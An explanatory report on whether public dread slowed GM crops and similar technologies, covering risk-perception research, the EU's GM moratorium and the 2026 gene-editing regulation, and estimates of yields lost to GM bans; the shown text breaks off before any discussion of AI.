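# Has public dread slowed beneficial technologies? Evidence from GM crops, food irradiation, stem cells and nuclear power, and what it suggests for AI

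## What public dread is, and how a slowdown is measured

Many technologies that later proved useful met strong public opposition when they were new. Examples include genetically modified (GM) crops, which gain new traits from genes inserted in the laboratory; food irradiation, which kills microbes and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams; research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can grow into any body tissue; and nuclear power. Supporters of each have argued that fear kept it from people who would have benefited. Critics answer that the products had too little to offer, or that caution was sensible at the time. The same argument has begun over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Settling the argument in any one case requires a clear definition of the fear and a way to estimate what would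 have happened without it.

### How psychologists measured dread

Dread is fear of a hazard that people feel to be catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary or unnatural. It can be far greater than the measured risk warrants. The idea took shape in *How safe is safe enough?*, a 1978 questionnaire study by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society. Each participant gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial.

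All participants then said how much safer, if at all, each activity should be, and rated it on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can avert the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

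The nine ratings overlap, so that people who call a risk involuntary, for example, also tend to call it uncontrollable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated ones, reduced the nine to two. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) popularized a version in which the dread factor combines lack of control, catastrophic and fatal outcomes, gut-level dread and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood.

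Nuclear power stood out on both factors. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts put it much lower. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately and depended more on how dreaded and how lethal a hazard seemed. When the psychologists asked how much worse a disastrous year would be than an average one, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 nuclear deaths, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American technical assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. (That figure leaves out later cancers, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks.)

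The same respondents rated X-rays as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded than nuclear power, though both involve ionising radiation, so radiation alone does not explain the reaction. Slovic's 1987 map of a longer list of hazards placed DNA technology near the top of the unknown factor but much closer to the middle on dread.

The pattern still held in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans in 2013 and found nearly the same ordering of risks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nuclear power had become more familiar, moving from an outlier on the unknown factor to tenth of 30, but it still drew the highest gut-level dread, at 5.28 out of 7 compared with 2.49 for X-rays.

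It is less clear how far dread leads people to demand restrictions. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it. In 1978, people also wanted larger cuts in the risks they judged greater. By 2013 this link between perceived risk and desired cuts had disappeared. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars between five and eight times safer. With 75 participants this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to infer from a high fear score that people want a ban.

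*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, a review of several decades of this work, makes a more general criticism. It argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained, and that researchers have measured dread badly. Part of the disagreement probably comes from averaging. Mean scores explain well why people in general fear reactors more than lawnmowers, but are much less useful for explaining why one person opposes a reactor that a neighbour accepts. A high dread score therefore makes it plausible that fear was behind a particular obstacle, but showing that it was requires evidence about the obstacle itself.

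### Moral objection and economic self-interest

Some people oppose a technology because they think it is wrong in itself, whether or not it is dangerous. This moral objection is clearest for embryonic stem cell research, since obtaining the cells normally destroys an embryo.

GM food is harder to classify. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked 859 Americans whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they would ban it no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. After dropping inconsistent answers, they found that 64 percent were opposed and 71 percent of those opponents would ban it regardless. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81 percent of opponents in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in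 France would also ban it regardless.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and doubted that proof of safety would change as few minds as these answers suggest. Among the self-described absolutists, perceived risk strongly predicted support for legal restrictions (a coefficient of 0.56), while disgust, which Scott's team had thought central, barely predicted it (0.08). Gray and Schein argue that these people already believe GM food is harmful, so to answer a question about harmless GM food they must imagine a world they do not think possible.

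Other attempts to separate these feelings have been inconclusive. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, tested 130 students in surveys spaced three weeks apart, so that questions about feelings would not influence answers about policy. A tendency to feel "creeped out", which they treat as a kind of fear, predicted absolute opposition to GM food and other new technologies, but a tendency to feel nausea did not. Scott's team replied in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear* that the new disgust measures were flawed. Bassarak, Pfister and Böhm (2017), in *Dispute and morality in the perception of societal risks*, found that ratings of dread and moral wrongness merged into a single dimension across 24 risks, although each still helped predict how risky people judged a hazard to be.

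Behaviour is probably a better guide than questionnaires to whether people dread a technology or object to it morally. People with a moral objection would be expected to keep objecting after the safety question is settled, and to stop when someone finds a way to avoid the act they object to. The distinction also affects how to interpret a delay. If dread holds back a safe product, the public has misjudged a risk, but people with a moral objection may have judged the risk correctly and be willing to give up the benefits.

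Money is a third source of opposition, often concealed by the other two. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) points out that GM seeds with built-in pest control took sales from chemical companies, many of them European, while most of the seed developers were American. Around 2000, farmers' spending on agricultural chemicals fell by about a tenth as they bought such seeds instead. Some wheat growers opposed GM wheat because larger harvests would push down their prices. Consumers stood to gain from cheaper food, but each gained so little that few had reason to lobby for it. Dread can still play a part, since a company that wants protection from a rival will get it more easily where voters already fear the rival's product. This makes it hard to say how much of a ban is due to money and how much to dread.

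### Three links between dread and cost

The claim that dread deprived people of a useful technology has three parts: dread caused an obstacle, the obstacle slowed the technology, and the slowdown left people worse off. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

Showing that dread caused the obstacle requires evidence about the gatekeeper, a body such as a regulator, court, retailer or funder whose refusal alone keeps a product from users. The useful evidence is the reasons the gatekeeper gave, whether its refusal followed a surge of public alarm, and whether gatekeepers facing the same commercial pressures but a calmer public decided differently. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) offered a framework for this step in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, to explain why risks that experts rate as minor can arouse strong concern and have large social and economic effects.

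An obstacle can be real but make little difference, as when a government bans a crop that no farmer wants to plant. Obstacles that do matter can have three effects. Delay means that the technology arrives or spreads later than it would have. Reduced reach means that it arrives on time but in fewer places or for fewer purposes, as when a country permits a GM crop for animal feed but not for people. Relocation means that the work moves to another place or funder instead of stopping. If a laboratory loses a government grant and continues with a private one, science as a whole may lose little beyond the months spent switching.

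Whether the slowdown did harm depends on what people used in the meantime. If an older method worked nearly as well, even a long delay did little harm.

### Estimating what would have happened

All three links depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the opposition or the rule it produced. Researchers can't observe this, so they have to estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

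Suppose two neighbouring regions grow the same crop. A new seed comes on the market, and one region bans it. The invented figures below are average yields in tonnes per hectare.

| | Before the seed | After the seed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the ban | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Region without the ban | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the ban the first region's yield would have risen by 1.0 tonne per hectare, as its neighbour's did, to 6.0. It reached 5.4, so the estimated loss is 0.6 tonnes per hectare. Comparing the two regions only in the later years would put the loss at 1.6 tonnes, but 1.0 of that gap existed before the ban. Looking only at the region with the ban would miss the loss, because yields there still rose.

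The estimate depends on that assumption, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two regions followed similar trends before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to without it. Regions also choose their own bans. If the first region has few insect pests, it had less to gain from a pest-resistant seed and less reason to permit it, so the neighbour's large gain overstates what the first region lost by banning it. Spillovers can also bias the estimate. A seed company that loses one market may abandon the crop altogether, so farmers in the other region lose too and the estimate is too small. If work moves from one region to the other, the comparison counts it twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second, and the estimate is too large.

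### What a delay costs

The cost of delay is the benefits lost because adoption came later, minus any harm the delay prevented. For example, a technology's benefits might start at $10 million in its first year, rise by $10 million a year to $100 million in year ten, and then stay level. If an obstacle delays the technology by five years, its benefits follow the same path but start five years later.

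| Years | Benefits on time | Benefits after the delay | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 6–10 | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| 11–14 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 450 | 500 |

From year 15 the two paths are identical. The loss is $500 million, of which $400 million falls in the first ten years. A quicker way to get the total is to multiply the five years of delay by the eventual $100 million a year. This works when the late technology starts as slowly as it would have without the delay, but latecomers often do better because they can copy what others have learned. If benefits after the delay rose by $20 million a year instead of $10 million, the loss would halve to $250 million.

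Discounting lowers the figure by giving less weight to money that arrives later. At 5 percent a year, the $500 million is worth about $351 million today. Economists disagree about the right rate, especially when the benefits are lives saved rather than dollars.

Avoided harm can change the answer much more. If the five years gave regulators time to find a fault that would have done $60 million of damage, the undiscounted cost falls to $440 million. Uncertain harm is harder to handle. Suppose the delay removed a one-in-twenty chance of a $10 billion disaster. That protection was worth $500 million on average, as much as the benefits lost. But nineteen times out of twenty, the disaster wouldn't have happened even without the delay, so people looking back would see only the loss and could mistake a reasonable precaution for a blunder.

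### The cases nobody counts

Hindsight also shapes which cases people study. The famous cases are technologies that opposition blocked and that later looked valuable. If twenty technologies aroused dread and gatekeepers blocked four, someone who studied only those four would conclude that dread always gets a technology blocked, when the true rate was one in five. People soon lose interest in technologies that were feared and then adopted anyway. They also overlook technologies that deserved the fear, because nobody counts those as lost benefits.

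Products that nobody developed have to be measured differently, because they have no sales, harvests or users to compare. GM crops give some idea of how much was lost. Zilberman and colleagues count hundreds of available traits to address pests, drought, heat and poor nutrition that farmers of wheat, rice and most fruits and vegetables do not use. Many of these traits would have failed in the field or found no buyers, so the full count overstates the loss from them. The count also leaves out projects that companies never started because they expected a refusal.

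## How opposition halted GM crop approvals in Europe

The European Union (EU) approved its first GM crops in 1996, the year American farmers began growing them commercially. In June 1999 its member governments stopped approving new ones, and approvals did not resume until 2004. Little in the early 1990s suggested this would happen. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) reports that European governments at the time accepted "substantial equivalence", the principle that regulators should not treat a GM crop more strictly than a conventionally bred one. Departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had been promoting biotechnology as an economic priority since the early 1980s.

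### From the first approvals to the moratorium

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop did its own safety studies and applied to one member state. If that state supported the application, the Commission and the other states could still object, which sent it into a longer EU-wide procedure. The directive did not require labels. The Commission proposed a separate law on novel foods in 1992, but governments quarrelled over labelling and did not adopt it until 1997. By then the EU had approved a GM soybean and a GM maize, which the new law did not cover.

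The first GM foods therefore arrived unlabelled and at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") had probably spread to people and caused a fatal brain disease. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the government's reversal discredited the kind of official expert who now vouched for GM food.

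Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, accepts that the BSE scandal damaged trust in regulators but doubts that it created the opposition. He cites survey evidence from before the food scandals in which a sizeable majority of Europeans already considered agricultural biotechnology harmful, and 85 percent of them wanted stricter regulation. Food scares also had little effect in the United States. In 2000, GM maize that regulators had cleared only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, but the public soon lost interest. BSE probably made it easier for campaigners to mobilise an existing unease.

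The conflict came into the open over the maize, a Bt variety from the Swiss company Novartis that carried a bacterial gene making it toxic to certain insect pests. The EU approved it on 18 December 1996 despite opposition from Austria, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Denmark, and Austria, Luxembourg and Italy immediately banned it. In April 1997 the EU's scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified. Removing the bans then required a decision by the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, but it refused to make one. The bans were still in place in September, when the Commission was demanding that the three countries drop them, and a government could now defy a favourable safety assessment with little consequence.

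Campaigners also targeted GM crops in fields and shops. In January 1998 members of the Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, destroyed Novartis maize seed at a depot in Nérac, and activists in several countries pulled up crops in field trials. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand foods in 1998, and larger rivals, including Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer, followed in 1999. Stephan attributes the retailers' response to the dominance of a few large chains in Europe, each with a lot to lose from a boycott, and to the many small farm, seed and grain-handling businesses, which made it easy to keep GM and non-GM supplies apart. American food companies were more dispersed and less exposed to boycotts.

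By 1998 the EU had approved 16 GM products and had 11 more applications pending, while several governments were using national safeguard clauses against products that the EU had cleared. In June 1999 Greece, France and a few other states persuaded the EU's environment ministers to suspend new approvals until stricter rules on safety and labelling were in place. Nobody changed the law. The blocking states simply had enough votes to stop approvals, which is why the moratorium is known as de facto. (Some scholars date it from 1998, when the last approvals went through.)

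In Tiberghien and Papic's account, ministers meant the suspension to calm public opinion. That supports the claim that public alarm led to the suspension, but it is less certain that the alarm was mainly dread. Stephan reports that in many European focus-group discussions of GM food, people did not use the word "risk" and spoke more often of danger and moral concerns. He also cites an analysis of the 2002 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in which perceived risk did not significantly affect whether people thought agricultural biotechnology useful or morally acceptable. Ministers probably faced a mixture of dread and moral objection.

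### Why timing mattered

A slow procedure gives opponents time to organise before any farmers are growing the crop and would object to losing it. The size of this effect cannot be judged from Europe alone, because there is no comparable region that approved GM crops quickly. Dargent and Urteaga (2019) make a closer comparison between three neighbouring Andean countries. Bolivia and Colombia approved GM crops before opposition had spread. Peru required a sequence of tests, and opposition spread before they were finished. In 2011 Peru's Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on growing GM crops, which it later extended to 2035.

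Early approval also seems hard to reverse. Bolivian farmers kept growing GM soybeans after the country adopted a constitution hostile to GM organisms in 2009. But three countries make a small sample, and they differ in more than timing. Eastern Bolivia has a large soybean export industry that wanted the seed, and Peru has no equivalent. With a strong soybean lobby, Peru might have approved the crop faster and defended it better, so the timing of approval may partly reflect how much farmers wanted it.

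Something similar happened inside the EU. It approved GM soybeans in 1996, just before the opposition peaked, and the livestock industry came to rely on importing them. GM crops meant to be grown in Europe came up for approval later, and most were not approved.

Slow approval alone was not enough to cause a lasting stoppage. Japan had its own public controversy between 1997 and 2000 and also adopted strict safety and labelling rules. Tiberghien and Papic note that the debate there then quieted and trade with the United States and Canada continued without disruption. They blame Europe's instability on its institutions, where so many bodies share authority that small states such as Austria, or alliances of self-declared GM-free regions, can repeatedly reopen a decision.

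### The deadlock after 2003

Between 2001 and 2003 the EU adopted the rules that ministers had asked for. They require companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label foods made from GM crops even when no modified DNA remains. Conventional food may contain up to 0.9 percent accidental GM material without a label. Approvals resumed in 2004, formally ending the moratorium.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had already taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the autumn of 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU on all the major issues, finding that it had unduly delayed its approval decisions and that the national bans lacked the risk assessments required by trade rules. The panel did not rule on whether GM products are safe. The ruling is good evidence that the moratorium was a real obstacle and more than ordinary administrative slowness, but it changed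 little in practice. Six years later Stephan counted only two current GM crops that the EU had approved for cultivation under either the old or the new system, a maize and a starch potato, and the Commission had failed to make governments repeal their bans.

The procedure that replaced the moratorium starts with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU created in 2002 to give independent scientific advice. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts an approval and puts it to a committee of national experts. If the committee cannot agree, the draft goes to an appeal body at a higher political level. Both bodies need a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant 55 percent of the member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the appeal body has no such majority for or against the draft, the Commission may approve the crop itself.

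*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) covers the votes on 50 GM crops from 2003 to 2015. The expert committee voted 61 times and reached a qualified majority once. The higher body voted 57 times and never reached one. In the higher body, Austria and Croatia opposed every application and the Netherlands supported every one. Statistically, the country voting explained most of the results, while the type of crop, the trait and the intended use made no apparent difference.

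In practice, then, the Commission decided. By 2015 the EU had cleared 61 GM crops for import and processing but only one for cultivation, while the United States had cleared 115 for cultivation. Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported protein, mainly soybeans, so banning GM feed would have been expensive. Shoppers also rarely notice GM feed, since companies must label the feed but not the meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. For feed, Europe's restrictions mostly raised costs and disrupted trade. The moratorium shifted much of the EU's soybean and maize buying from the United States to Brazil and Argentina, and importers still have to keep unapproved varieties out of their shipments.

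In April 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock over planting with a directive that lets each member state ban the cultivation of a GM crop even after the EU has approved it. This was meant to stop hostile governments from blocking crops across the EU by letting them ban those crops at home. Smart and colleagues doubted this would work, because the votes had depended so little on the particular crop. Nineteen of the 28 member states soon opted out for all or part of their territory, including the Netherlands, despite its record of supporting approvals.

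Opposition delayed the planting of GM crops by decades in most of the EU, and the crops of the 1990s may never be grown there. The EU accepted GM crops as animal feed but hardly ever as labelled food. Companies moved research to countries where they had a better chance of selling the result. BASF, the German company that developed the starch potato, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. How much output Europe and others lost through the bans depends on how much the seeds would have added to their harvests. Europe's opposition also affected African governments that feared for their exports.

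### What scientific bodies concluded about safety

Scientific bodies have consistently found that eating approved GM crops is no riskier than eating conventional ones. In 2010 the Commission's own research department reviewed more than 130 EU-funded projects, carried out over 25 years by more than 500 research groups, and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventional plant breeding. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on the market differed from conventional crops in their risks to human health. EFSA had given a favourable opinion on the crops that European governments then failed to agree on.

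These conclusions apply to the crops that regulators have examined and to genetic modification as a method. They do not guarantee that every future product will be safe, so regulators still assess each crop individually. Concerns about farming practice have more support. Herbicide-tolerant crops let farmers spray a whole field and kill only the weeds, and heavy reliance on one herbicide has bred weeds that resist it. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classified glyphosate, the herbicide most often used with these crops, as probably carcinogenic, although that finding is disputed and applies to the chemical, not the inserted gene.

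Europeans who refused GM food in 1999 for fear of being poisoned were therefore probably mistaken about the size of the risk, but those who opposed herbicide-tolerant crops because of their effects on farming had a better case. Any estimate of the harm done by the moratorium should give it some credit for the weed problems Europe avoided, but little for protecting health.

### Did producers or the public decide?

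Public alarm may have mattered less than it seemed if some groups profited from the bans. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology* that restrictive rules mainly served established sellers of pesticides and conventional seed, who benefited when the public stayed wary or at least uncertain. A ban would also help some farmers by shielding them from rivals with lower production costs. Organic producers had a further reason to favor bans, because stray GM pollen or grain can cost them their premium price.

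The producer explanation and the public-opinion explanation lead to different expectations.

| | If producers decided | If public opinion decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rules tighten | Pesticide makers and farm groups ask for restrictions | Alarm rises first, and industry resists or follows |
| Which crops a government opposes | Those that compete with its own farmers and chemical firms | GM crops in general |
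| Once European firms own the technology | Restrictions ease | Restrictions last until opinion softens |

The events before 1999 fit the public-opinion explanation better. Stephan found little evidence that European industry or mainstream farming organisations played a major part in creating strict rules. Large European firms sold biotechnology in the same world markets as their American competitors, and they lost research sites and customers when the European market collapsed. The maize that set off the first national bans came from a Swiss company. In France, the government and mainstream farmers at first saw GM crops as a competitive advantage, and most farmers turned away from them only after consumers did.

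Graff's team can reply that a company need not lobby for a restriction to benefit from it. Pesticide makers could have benefited by doing nothing about the public's fear. This makes the team's explanation hard to refute, because the records would look similar whether the industry quietly profited from the restrictions or fought them and lost. Their argument explains why biotechnology had so few powerful defenders in Europe better than it explains why the opposition arose.

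They also cite an analysis that found no significant difference between early European and American attitudes to biotechnology. If opinion started out alike on both continents, it cannot by itself explain why policy diverged. But attitudes later diverged too. Stephan finds that American concern peaked in 2001–2002 and then faded, and in open-ended American surveys about food labels, only 1 to 2 percent of people named GM ingredients as a top concern. In Europe, only 27 percent of Eurobarometer respondents viewed GM food positively in 2005, and 23 percent did in 2010. Policy may have caused part of that hostility, since bans and warning labels suggest there is something to fear. None of the surveys cited on either side establishes how much policy shaped opinion.

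The voting record also counts against the simplest producer explanation, that governments opposed GM crops to protect their own farmers. Governments protecting their maize growers should have objected more to GM maize than to GM cotton or soybeans, which few Europeans grow, but they did not vote that way. Countries with large organic sectors might still have opposed every GM crop for commercial reasons, and the analysis cannot separate that motive from public opinion. Even Zilberman and colleagues, who stress the conflict between European pesticide makers and American seed companies, concede that the fate of GM crops depends largely on the goodwill of voters. On balance, public opinion looks like the main cause of the moratorium, with commercial interests helping to keep the restrictions in place.

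### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

The last row of the table can now be tested too, because European companies acquired the technology years ago. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the leading American GM seed firm, in 2018. In July of that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM law of 2001 covered plants made by gene editing, a family of newer methods that change a plant's DNA at chosen points, usually without adding genes from an unrelated species. In a 2021 study the Commission concluded that the law was unsuited to such plants, partly because laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same change by natural mutation. It proposed new rules in 2023.

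The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In this category, breeders may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) at a chosen site, or delete a stretch of any length, with at most three changes in any sequence that codes for a protein. They may also insert DNA from a plant that could be crossed with the crop, if the insertion does not interrupt one of the crop's own genes or if the resulting combination already exists in plants available to breeders. The regulation allows up to 20 changes in total for each basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may carry more changes than maize, which has two.

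Once authorities confirm that a plant meets these criteria, the law treats it as a conventional crop, with no GM risk assessment. Suppliers must label the seed, and the plant appears in a public database, but food made from it needs no GM label. This removes several of the ways opponents stopped GM crops in the 1990s, because shoppers cannot identify the food to boycott it and governments cannot opt out of planting the crop. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), a critical commentary by a German research and campaign group, calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary and estimates that more than 90 percent of plants from the new techniques could reach the market without a mandatory environmental assessment. The rules could open the way for low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, all of which are on sale or in advanced development outside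 the EU.

Plants with larger or more complex changes fall into category 2. They remain under GM law, with risk assessment, authorisation, traceability and food labels, and governments may still ban their cultivation. Assessors can tailor the data they request to each plant, and developers of traits such as drought tolerance get help and a faster assessment. Plants designed to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide go into category 2 however small the change. The stated reasons are resistant weeds, rising herbicide use and harm to pollinators. Transgenic plants, which carry genes from species that could not cross with them, stay entirely under the old rules, as do GM animals and microorganisms. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

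The reform only partly supports the producer explanation. Restrictions did ease after European companies had come to own the technology. According to AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long called for rules based on a plant's genetics instead of the method used to produce it. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and farm cooperatives, welcomed the result. But producers had to wait eight years after the court ruling, and the rules eased only for plants that resemble conventional ones, which suggests that their influence was limited. The exclusion of insecticidal plants protects sales of sprayed insecticides, but it is weak evidence of lobbying because environmental groups had also campaigned against such crops.

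When the Council adopted its position in April 2026, Austria and Croatia voted against it, as they had on every GM crop at the higher level between 2003 and 2015. Hungary, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia also voted against. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, even though Germany is home to Bayer and BASF and its largest seed company wanted the law. The 18 states in favour had about 66 percent of the EU's population, just above the 65 percent required.

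Opponents have since challenged the regulation in court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, a report by the campaign group GMWatch, describes two cases from September 2026. Slovakia has sued in the Court of Justice, and German organic breeders and other businesses have sued in the EU's lower court. The businesses want the regulation annulled because it drops the testing and labelling of some modified plants. Their interest is commercial, but it depends on public attitudes, since customers pay extra for GM-free food only if they want to avoid GM food. A statement on the suit, also published by GMWatch, says Europe has grown almost no GM crops because consumers and the market opposed them.

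The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the court ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules. Bt maize like the variety Austria banned in 1997 will stay under those rules after 2028. It will still need a full GM authorisation, and any member state may still forbid its farmers to plant it.

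## What bans on GM crops have cost in lost harvests

Nearly all GM crops grown today are Bt or herbicide-tolerant, and they yield no more than conventional crops in fields free of pests and weeds. Under a ban, farmers therefore lose whatever harvest insects and weeds destroy despite other controls, plus any money the seed would have saved on spraying. The lost harvest may be a large part of the crop for cotton growers in a hot country who can afford little insecticide, but close to nothing for well-equipped maize growers in a cool country.

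### Evidence from farms

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton, including both farm surveys and field trials. On average, GM crops yielded 22 percent more than conventional ones, needed 37 percent less pesticide and earned farmers 68 percent more profit, even though the seed was more expensive. Most of these gains came from insect resistance, which raised yields by 25 percent and cut pesticide use by 42 percent. Herbicide tolerance raised yields by 9 percent and did not significantly change pesticide use. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones.

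Klümper and Qaim found that industry-funded studies did not report significantly larger gains, although critics often suspect that seed companies paid for the favourable results. A harder problem is that farmers choose their own seed, and early adopters tend to be better farmers with more money, so some of their extra harvest would have come anyway. Assigning the seed at random avoids this. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Bangladesh in which Bt aubergine yielded about 50 percent more and cut pesticide costs by 40 percent. But bans apply to whole countries, and no farm trial can show what happens when a whole country switches to GM crops.

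### A comparison across crops, countries and years

*National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2023) estimated the effect of GM crops on national yields, using data on 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Each observation is one crop in one country in one year. GM varieties of four of these crops (cotton, maize, rapeseed and soybean) went on sale in 1996. Farmers had no GM seed for wheat, rice and other major crops, whatever their governments allowed.

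Those other crops add a third comparison to the two in an ordinary difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a country approves GM cotton, and its cotton yields then rise by 50 percent while its wheat yields rise by 20. In a country that bans GM cotton, cotton yields rise by 25 percent and wheat yields by 15. Cotton's gain exceeds wheat's by 30 percentage points in the first country and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of approval is 20 points. Comparing only the two countries' cotton would have given 25, because that figure includes some of the first country's general progress in farming.

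Their main equation makes this comparison for all the crops and countries at once:

ln y(i,c,t) = δ(i,t) + γ(c,i) + λ(c,t) + Σ α(j) · 1[t − E(i,c) = j] + ε(i,c,t)

- y(i,c,t) is the yield of crop c in country i in year t. Taking its natural logarithm (ln) makes the effects proportional.
- δ(i,t) absorbs whatever affects all of a country's crops in a given year, such as a drought or a fertiliser subsidy.
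- γ(c,i) absorbs lasting differences in how well a country suits a crop.
- λ(c,t) absorbs worldwide changes in one crop, such as better conventional maize.
- E(i,c) is the year of the first GM harvest. The bracketed term equals 1 when year t falls j years after it and 0 otherwise, so α(j) is the effect of GM approval j years on. Negative values of j cover the years before.
- ε(i,c,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

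Hansen and Wingender treat a country as allowing a GM crop from the first harvest that farmers could gather and sell without breaking an enforced ban. That date can differ from the legal one by years. Pakistan did not formally approve GM cotton until 2010, but its farmers were growing it from Indian seed by about 2003. Honduras permits GM maize only in parts of three of its 18 regions, so Hansen and Wingender count it as having a ban.

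In the ten years before the first GM harvest, maize and cotton yields show no sign of pulling ahead in the countries that later approved GM seed. None of the α values for those years differs significantly from zero, and a joint test gives p = 0.98, meaning that chance alone would almost always produce differences at least this large. Yields rise only after approval, as the seed spreads. Ten years on, GM varieties cover 80 percent of the crop's area and average yields are about 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Since a fifth of the area still has conventional seed, the gain on the fields that switched is nearer 50 percent.

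### Large gains in poor, warm countries

The 40 percent figure is an average, and the differences around it are big. Hansen and Wingender fitted a second equation that gives each crop a steady yearly gain. They let that gain vary with a country's income and its number of frosty days, because frost kills pests and weeds and richer farmers have other ways to control them. The equation also controls for harvested area, because average yields fall when farmers extend a crop onto poorer land.

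In a country with India's income and climate, the yearly gain for maize is 0.050 log points. Over ten years that adds up to 0.50, and since e^0.50 is about 1.65, yields end up roughly 65 percent higher. (The published figure is 64 percent, from the unrounded coefficient.) The other crops work the same way:

| Crop | Yearly gain, India-like country | After ten years | Yearly gain, US-like country | After ten years |
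|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.062 | +86% | 0.018 | +20% |
| Maize | 0.050 | +64% | 0.007 | +7% |
| Rapeseed | 0.048 | +62% | 0.005 | +5% |
| Soybean | 0.036 | +43% | −0.008 | −8% |

These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the Indian maize figure is 0.014, so the ten-year gain could be anywhere from about 25 percent to more than 100 percent. In US-like conditions, only the cotton estimate is distinguishable from zero, and only weakly.

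### The $39 billion gained and the $69 billion lost

Hansen and Wingender calculated each country's harvest with and without GM seed and valued the difference at 2019 producer prices. If the seed raises yields by 64 percent, a country that bans it and harvests 100 tonnes could have harvested 164. They used the same ratio to work out how much less countries that grow GM crops would have harvested without them. They assume that land and other inputs stay the same and that the full yield gain is reached after eleven harvests.

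By this estimate, GM crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's harvests in 2019. Growing the same amount without them would have taken another 48 million hectares of cropland, an increase of 3.4 percent and an area about the size of Spain. If every country with a ban had lifted it ten years earlier, output in 2019 would have been $69 billion higher. The full potential of the existing seeds was therefore $108 billion, and the world obtained about 36 percent of it, a share often quoted as "one third of its potential."

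The share differs greatly by crop. The last column below divides the gain already made by the sum of the two gains.

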